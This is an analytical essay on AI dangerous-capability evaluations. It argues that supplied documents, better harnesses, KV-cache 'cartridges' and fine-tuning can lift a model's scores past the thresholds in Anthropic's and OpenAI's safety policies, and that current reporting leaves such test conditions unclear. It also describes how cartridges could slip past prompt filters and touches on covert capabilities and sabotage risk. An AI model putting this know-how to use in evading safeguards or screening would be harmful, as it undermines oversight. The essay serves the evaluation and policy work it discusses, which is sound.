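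The 2024 rule comes closest to covering documents. Evaluators who have to match an adversary's efforts should presumably give the model a manual if the adversary would, although Anthropic doesn't mention manuals in its summary of the rule. The sixfold buffer was measured in scale, to allow for larger models. A document can raise a model's score without further training, so a buffer measured in scale can't be used to work out how much room to leave for documents.

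Anthropic said it dropped the specifics in 2024 because particular methods go out of date as research advances and because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. These are good reasons not to write a percentage of compute into a policy, but much weaker reasons to leave out a requirement to state which documents, tools and search access the model had, since that requirement would make sense whatever the method.

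Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still allowed the company to keep a model under its existing safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It is hard to know how far away a model is without a test that includes documents.

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public history of the policy. In October 2024, it listed where it had fallen short of the first version. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning, and best-of-N, which takes several answers and keeps the best. Best-of-N alone can make a large difference, since repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success.

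Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps. Another round of tests had finished three days late, which gave the teams time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic could report these lapses because the policy in force at the time set requirements that it hadn't met. Under version 3.4, an evaluator could leave out every relevant document without breaking any rule on how to test, though Anthropic may well use documents in its tests anyway.

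### What the assumed attacker has

The thresholds for weapons describe the people who might misuse a model. The threshold for known chemical or biological weapons concerns individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches this threshold if it lets the team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

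Anthropic specifies the actors' education and the team's funding. It doesn't specify which documents they have access to. An evaluator can infer some of this, since a graduate can use a university library and a recent PhD knows the journals. But the definition leaves open whether the team has a specialist's unpublished protocols, which might make the specialist unnecessary.

A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world in which people have access only to the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline keeps a developer from arguing that each new model adds little to the one before. But it doesn't specify which documents people have. A paper published in 2026 might explain a step that only specialists used to know. If the comparison team, limited to 2023 models, has the paper, the measured uplift includes only what the new model adds to it, as in the earlier formula for uplift given a document.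 If the team doesn't have the paper, the uplift includes the paper's contribution too. A developer could therefore reach opposite findings about the same model and stay within the wording both times.

The threshold for automated research largely avoids the problem of choosing which documents to supply in a test. A model can meet it if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and the automation of research is plausibly one of the reasons. Agents that do research inside a company presumably work with its code and notes, so the rate of progress reflects whatever they learn from that material. A measure like this would be useless for weapons, because the risk has to be assessed before any harm occurs.

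In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A developer that can't tell which documents might unlock a dangerous skill could likewise add safeguards before it finds that any do.

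### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of the current version, promised clearer guidance on how the company evaluates models and discloses the results. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 version to explain OpenAI's latest finding.

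A model reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two cybersecurity thresholds, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, using tools and without human involvement. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal.

Both descriptions are of a model that needs little from a person. A model that could carry out the whole attack only after reading a guide would need more than a goal from the user, so the second description, read literally, doesn't cover it. The first might, because it allows tools, but it's unclear whether a folder of reference documents counts as a tool. A skill that the model gains from a document could therefore fall outside the threshold, even if the evaluator had measured it. Anthropic's threshold for new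 weapons depends on what a team could accomplish with the model, so it could more easily cover skills the model gains from documents the team supplies.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that additional evaluations led the company to conclude that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold. Giving the model a manual that the tests left out would hardly matter for a positive finding like this one, but it could reverse a finding that a model has *not* reached a threshold.

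A model rated Critical can still be released widely. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development and call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rates Critical, to all users on several ChatGPT plans and to developers, with the protections built for Astra.

Help Net Security reports that the model costs $1 per million input tokens, so a user could give it 300 manuals of 100,000 tokens each for about $30, not counting its answers. That cost would not stop a malicious user, though the safeguards might. A framework that describes attackers by their budgets therefore leaves out the more important limit, which is whether they can obtain the right text.

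### What Anthropic tells outsiders

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 in February 2026, it said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Its main way of doing this is the Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report must cover the relevant models' evaluations and results, the safeguards, and the reasoning about each threat.

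Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents much of its assessment of misalignment as numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the report lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. An outsider can follow an argument in this form more easily than a bare list of scores. But a claim that a model probably can't do something still depends on what material the model was given when it failed.

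Anthropic may redact a public Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect its intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy. The legal reasons include contracts with third parties and national security restrictions. A list of the documents that helped a model most with a dangerous task would be an obvious candidate for redaction on public safety grounds. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly.

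Disclosing redactions doesn't help a reader much if the report never contained the information. The policy doesn't require a list of supplied documents, so Anthropic can leave the list out of the full report and have no redaction to disclose. A reader can't tell whether the evaluators used documents and chose not to mention them, or used none.

Outside reviewers comment on whether a report contains enough information to assess the risk, and Anthropic wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. It redacts their copy only as needed to comply with legal prohibitions or maintain its legal rights. But a full review is required only if the report covers a model over the automated research threshold and has redactions that prevent an outsider from judging its conclusions. A model that had crossed only a weapons threshold would not require one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's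 oversight bodies, can request a review in other cases. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted report.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to provide detailed information about them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results for both conditions. Testing without safeguards gives an estimate of what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights, while testing with them on shows whether they work.

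The first test needs a model that doesn't refuse. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so they may have to build a "helpful-only" version for the test.

Readers can be misled if a developer reports only what a model can do without safeguards, or only how often it refuses with them. If a model is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses with them, the developer can perhaps offer it through a monitored service but has to keep its weights secure. If a model has no dangerous abilities but answers every dangerous question, it may be safe to release, but the next model will need better safeguards. A reader who sees only the refusal results can't tell the first model from one whose weights would be safe to publish.

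When Bowen and colleagues surveyed what developers had reported about earlier models, only one of six developers had clearly done both.

| Developer and models | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported for a "low-refusal" version, mainly as thresholds crossed or not | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported, but without specific refusal rates |
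| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear which version it tested for weapons | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Not reported | A brief test of refusals |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

These reports are old, and practice may have improved since, but they show how easily a vague description can leave a test condition unclear. Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for attackers but didn't give enough detail to show which version it had tested. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models supposedly running "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Anthropic didn't specify how often a low-refusal model refuses. An entry such as "the model had access to relevant literature" would be just as hard to interpret.

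Outside evaluators had less access. According to Bowen and colleagues, METR and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) mostly tested the safeguarded versions of the models through the developers' ordinary interfaces. Testing only those versions makes it hard to tell whether a model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it.

Bowen and colleagues tried their approach on GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They first roughly measured ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the deployed models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three each complied with 10 to 15 per cent.

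o1 and GPT-4o scored 70 to 75 per cent on ability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 per cent. If the acceptable limit is 60 per cent, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, o1 can be released through a monitored interface, and the other two might be safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80 per cent, all four are acceptable, though GPT-4o still needs better safeguards for the sake of its successors. Bowen and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration.

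The models answered the ability-score questions from memory, so this was a bare-model test. If supplied documents raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by little more than five points, the score would exceed the 60 per cent limit, and the advice would change from possible open release to guarding the weights. The limit would also need rethinking, because a knowledge test taken with the textbook open largely tests reading. Switching off the safeguards shows what the model will say when it doesn't refuse, but it doesn't give the model any new documents.

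Regulators have considered requiring developers to report both results. Bowen and colleagues quote the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which would require a developer's report to compare the risk "with and without safety and security mitigations". They warned that later drafts might not keep this requirement, so the draft may not match what the Code now requires. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, did not explicitly require this comparison.

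### Results with and without documents

Much of the same argument applies to documents, and the two conditions also affect each other. The table gives invented results for 100 dangerous tasks.

| | No document | With document |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 20 | 65 |
| Safeguards on | 3 | 40 |

A developer that followed the 2025 proposal but supplied no documents would publish the figures 20 and 3, and its safeguards would appear to prevent 85 per cent of successes. With a document, they prevent only 25 of 65, or 38 per cent. Safeguards could be less effective with a document if a user who already has a protocol asks only for help with one harmless-looking step, such as converting units or explaining a term. They could also be more effective, since a filter may spot a pasted protocol full of dangerous terms more easily than a vague question. The developer has to measure the fourth number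 because it can't be calculated from the other three.

Bowen and colleagues discuss the objection that a developer needs only one convincing argument that a model is safe, and can stop testing once it has one. This objection also applies to documents. If a model with no safeguards still fails the test tasks when given the best available documents, its score without documents adds nothing to the decision to release it. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also guide a developer's plans. Comparing scores with and without documents helps the developer decide how much effort to put into protecting the weights and how much into screening what users paste in.

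The comparison also helps a reader judge a reassuring result, because the score with documents doesn't by itself show whether they helped. Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 20 per cent with documents, well below a threshold of 50. If the score without them was also 20 per cent, the documents may have been useless, and better ones might still raise the score. If it was 2 per cent, documents clearly matter for these tasks, and the reader will want to know how hard the developer looked for good ones.

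The condition "without safeguards" is easier to define than "with documents." In principle, a model without safeguards is one particular model, even if developers disagree about what counts as a low rate of refusal. "With documents" could refer to any of thousands of texts, so a developer would have to name the actor it had in mind and describe the documents that actor could collect. Readers couldn't compare scores from two developers that used different collections, so an outside body would have to give both the same documents. METR's 2024 guidelines don't resolve this, because a manual fits neither of their two categories of missing information.

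Publishing the results of tests with supplied documents is also riskier than reporting that a model is dangerous without its safeguards, which doesn't reveal how to remove them. If a report names the paper that raised the score from 20 to 65, an attacker knows what to download. Even collecting the documents creates a risk, because a folder of the most useful texts for a dangerous task is worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues raise the same concern about helpful-only models and recommend strict access controls.

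Bowen and colleagues' proposal for sensitive results would work well for information about supplied documents. The developer would give the full methods and results to a government body such as an AI safety institute, which would publish a summary. The public could learn, for example, that the evaluators supplied 40 openly available papers and two expert-written protocols and that the score rose by 45 points, but only the institute would see the titles. At a minimum, Bowen and colleagues want developers to state publicly whether a model crossed each threshold. Developers should at least also disclose whether the model was given documents.

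A developer that already gives the model a search tool could reasonably rely on it to find what a novice would paste in from public sources. This also saves the evaluator from having to guess which documents matter. But a search tool can't reach a leaked manual or a text that nobody has put online. The model may also choose the wrong documents or, as agents sometimes did in SkillsBench, not open the right one.

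A log of the documents the model opened would show whether its search found the right ones. If an agent failed a task after reading the right protocol, that is fairly good evidence that the protocol isn't enough. If it never opened the protocol, the evaluator has in effect tested the bare model. The test harness can record this automatically, and a developer could publish how often the agent opened a relevant document, without naming the documents.

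## Why can a test result go out of date when the weights stay the same?

A released model's weights may stay the same for years, but people keep publishing papers and manuals, writing skill documents and improving harnesses. If a developer found in March that no available document took its model over a threshold, that finding covers only the documents and harnesses available at the time.

The earlier notation held the harness constant. To let it vary, write s(M, H, D) for the score of model M in harness H with document D. At time t, the quantity that counts for misuse is close to

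the highest s(M, H, D) over every H and D that the actor could obtain at time t.

People can rarely withdraw a text or program once others have copied it, so the range available to a model grows, and the highest score the model can reach with any of them almost never falls. The score an individual user gets can still fall, for example because a bigger library makes the right document harder to find.

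### From 37,000 skill documents to two million

Li and colleagues counted two million public skill documents in spring 2026. A count in January had found about 37,000. A wider search may explain part of the increase, but the dates on the files also suggest rapid growth. The busiest day, 7 April, accounts for 33,692 documents, nearly as many as the January count.

The average document is mediocre, but an attacker needs only one good one. Suppose one public document in 100,000 would unlock a particular dangerous task. The January library of 37,000 documents would have a 31 per cent chance of containing one, while a library of two million should contain about 20. An evaluator who tried every document in January would probably have found none that unlocked the task, and that result would have been correct at the time. The real increase in risk is smaller than this suggests, because the larger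 count includes duplicates and an attacker still has to find the right document.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many human players needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it condenses the earlier part, which is called compaction.

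| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 36 points. The better result also cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100, so an attacker with a small budget would have no reason to choose the weaker harness.

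OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests a cause. In July, the company investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a list of recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reported the two changes together, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. It was also testing its own model, so ARC Prize's later results for Astra are better evidence that the overall effect is large.

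Neither harness gave Astra a manual, so both scores are values of s(M, H, none), and everything Astra knew about a particular game came from playing it. The gap therefore measures how much the score depends on the harness and is not direct evidence about learning from a document. An agent that loses its reasoning after every step might also lose what it had worked out from a manual, but ARC Prize did not test that.

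Scores on SkillsBench are a more direct hint that the harness affects results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 50.1 per cent with skill documents in the OpenHands harness. *Think with Skills* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.7 per cent for the same model in Claude Code, also with expert documents. Different teams ran the two tests, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

Harness changes also make it easy to misread progress between models. After Astra's release, press reports compared its score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. Astra is clearly the stronger model, but Sol could also have closed some of the apparent gap with a better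 harness. A developer that compares this year's test with last year's could likewise credit new weights with an ability that the old ones would have shown in a better harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results for each model, labelled by harness.

### Making new documents from old manuals and past work

Someone can also improve a document that already existed when the developer ran its tests. *Anything2Skill* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It splits manuals, conversations and logs into passages, and a language model lists the procedures that each passage supports. The model then expands each procedure into a skill document with the steps, the conditions for using it, the cautions and the expected output. The system merges duplicates and stores the resulting documents in a library that an agent can search.

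GPT-5.4 mini was tested on two programs that users control with typed commands. One, qsv, processes tables of data, and the other manages software projects on GitHub.

| Material for the agent | qsv | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 64.7% |
| Three entries from the documentation | 95.4% | 76.5% |
| Skill documents made from the documentation | 92.0% | 82.3% |
| Both | 98.9% | 94.1% |

The skill documents came from the same documentation as the retrieved entries, yet adding them to those entries raised success on GitHub by almost 18 percentage points. The agent with both also had more text to work from, and a search that returned ten entries instead of three might have closed some of the gap. The test was probably small, since the GitHub scores match 11, 13, 14 and 16 successes out of 17 tasks. If so, the agent with skill documents alone completed only one more task than the agent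 with retrieved entries alone.

Many automated systems for writing skill documents do worse than this. In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called Skill-α to write skill documents. Skill-α reads a source piece by piece. After each piece, it can add, correct, merge or delete sections, or leave the document unchanged. During training, an edit earned a reward if GPT-4o, whose weights stayed fixed, did better on a related question with the new version of the document than with the previous one.

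On CL-bench, GPT-4o scored 8.6 per cent with only the benchmark's original text and 10.4 per cent when it also had a skill document from Skill-α. On tasks that involve carrying out a procedure, its score rose from 4.3 to 9.7 per cent. Documents from four other automatic methods lowered its average score to between 6.4 and 7.3 per cent.

The gains were larger when the skill documents came from an agent's own experience. The researchers recorded GPT-4o working as a customer service agent for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and Skill-α turned the records into skill documents. On new tasks, these documents raised GPT-4o's success rate from 33.3 to 55.8 per cent. They also raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had played no part in making them, from 63.3 to 70.8 per cent. The airline scores are all multiples of five points, which suggests a small test set. Skill-α added only one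 point for GPT-4o and four for Claude on another benchmark, which it had not been trained on, while all seven other methods lowered both models' averages.

The customer service agents improved without anyone publishing a new manual or changing either model's weights. When ARC Prize gave Astra a workspace for running code, the agent built up its own material in a similar way. In one maze game, it wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. An agent that keeps such files can start its next job with them. A pre-release test that begins every task with an empty folder measures the agent without files from earlier tasks, but a patient attacker can let it practise and build them up.

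### Storing a document in a cache or in the weights

A user may not need to put the document in the prompt. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for every token and uses them to process later tokens. The store of these numbers, called the KV cache, grows with the prompt, so long documents take up a lot of memory.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a small cache for each document in advance and leave the model's weights frozen. When they trained the cache only to predict the document's text, the model recited the text perfectly but answered other questions poorly. So they had the model quiz itself on sections of the document, and adjusted the cache until the model answered much as it would with the section in its prompt. Across their tests, these "cartridges" matched the quality of a full prompt using about one thirty-ninth of the memory.

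A cartridge can also hold a document that is too long for the prompt. The researchers compressed a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook into a cartridge for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a window of about 128,000 tokens. The model's translations scored 11 points higher on the chrF scale with the cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt. An evaluator who had filled the window from the start of the book would have underestimated what the model could do with the whole book. But a well-chosen selection of pages did as well as the cartridge, so an expert could have found much of the gain without training a cartridge.

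*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) instead trains the document into the weights. The method splits a text into separate rules or facts and generates thousands of questions from three examples. The model answers each question with the relevant rules in its prompt, and is then trained to give the same answer without them. The paper tests this on a shop's 30 discount rules, about 20,000 tokens of basketball trading regulations and the Kalamang materials. With up to 16,000 generated questions, an 8-billion-parameter model did roughly as well as, or better than, it did with the text in its prompt. Fine-tuning on a raw document often works badly, as the experiments with fictional celebrities showed, so the generated questions probably matter a great deal.

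Whether the result counts as a new model affects whether anyone has to test it again. If M′ is a version of M trained with SIEVE on document D, then

s(M′, none) ≈ s(M, D).

M′ has different weights, so the old bare score no longer applies and M′ should count as a new model. A cartridge is more like a supplied document, because it doesn't change the weights and a user can unload it. An earlier test of the model with the same text gives a rough idea of what the cartridge can do, unless the text was too long for the prompt. But if a company loads one cartridge for all its users, the product has a new bare score, and the company should assess it like a retrained model.

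Cartridges also make screening harder, because a filter that searches users' prompts for dangerous protocols can't find one stored as a file of numbers. A company that runs models for others could ask to see the source document before loading a cartridge, but it would need a way to check that the cartridge was made from that document.

### Training a released model to use documents better

Training can also help a model get more from the same documents, as Zhou and colleagues show with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Before acting, their trained version turns the relevant skill documents into a plan written like a computer program, with numbered steps, inputs, branches and checks.

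To make the training data, the researchers took public skill documents, left out the 174 that appear in SkillsBench, and had DeepSeek V4 Pro write tasks based on the rest. They kept a task only if DeepSeek solved it and Qwen did not. They then trained Qwen on DeepSeek's successful plans and actions, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks.

| Version of Qwen, always with the expert documents | SkillsBench tasks solved |
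|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.0% |
| Untrained, with a prompt to write the plan first | 45.0% |
| Trained on DeepSeek's plans and actions | 60.0% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 62.0% |

The first ten points came from a better prompt, so a careful evaluator could have found them before release. The remaining 17 required changes to the weights. Zhou and colleagues give no margins of error, and the last two points may be due to chance. They also didn't test the trained model without documents, so some of its improvement may reflect general skill at agent work, learned from DeepSeek's example, rather than better use of documents.

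For a release decision, the cause matters less than the size of the change. A developer that had tested this model with expert documents would have found it 15 points below the 50 per cent threshold imagined earlier for SkillsBench. After the training, it scored 12 points above that threshold. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to do such training for a customer, or test the result before making it available. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train the model without telling anyone.

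### When to test again

A fixed timetable is the easiest rule to check. Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months, but the company can publish one on time without running a new test that uses the latest documents and harnesses.

Between retests, the developer has to rely on a safety margin, and the two need to fit together. Suppose the best score that anyone can get from a model rises by 3 points a month and the developer tests it every six months. On the day of the test, the model has to be at least

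3 × 6 = 18 points

below the threshold. That works if progress is steady, but a new harness can arrive in a day. Astra's 36-point gap between harnesses would use up the margin twice over.

Retesting after particular events handles sudden jumps better, provided the developer decides in advance which events count. Obvious ones include a new way of managing context, a training method like that of Zhou and colleagues, and a newly published protocol on a subject that a threshold covers. The developer could also rerun a benchmark of harmless tasks, such as SkillsBench, each month with the best current harness and documents, and repeat the tests on dangerous tasks if the model's score had jumped. With 261 runs each time, two scores near 50 per cent can differ by eight or nine points by chance, so a rise of ten points would be a sensible trigger. More runs would allow a lower trigger. The monthly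 benchmark would detect improvements in harnesses and training, but not the effect of a leaked manual that helps with only one dangerous task.

Monitoring can reveal some abilities that the developer failed to predict. A company that runs its own model may notice many users pasting in the same unfamiliar protocol, or agents completing security tasks that they used to fail. It can then tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. But it learns of the ability only after someone has used it, which may be too late if one success is enough to do serious harm.

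A developer that has published the weights can do neither. Later tests can, for example, prompt software companies to repair their systems sooner, but they can't take the ability back. The margin at release therefore has to cover years of new documents, harnesses and training methods, and nobody knows how large it should be.

The developer can measure part of what it would otherwise guess. Before release, it could train a copy of the model to follow documents on harmless tasks, then test that copy in the best available harness with the dangerous documents. The training would probably cost little compared with building the model, since Zhou and colleagues reached 60 per cent with about 900 tasks. If the copy crosses the threshold, the developer should expect that a copy trained by someone else will too.
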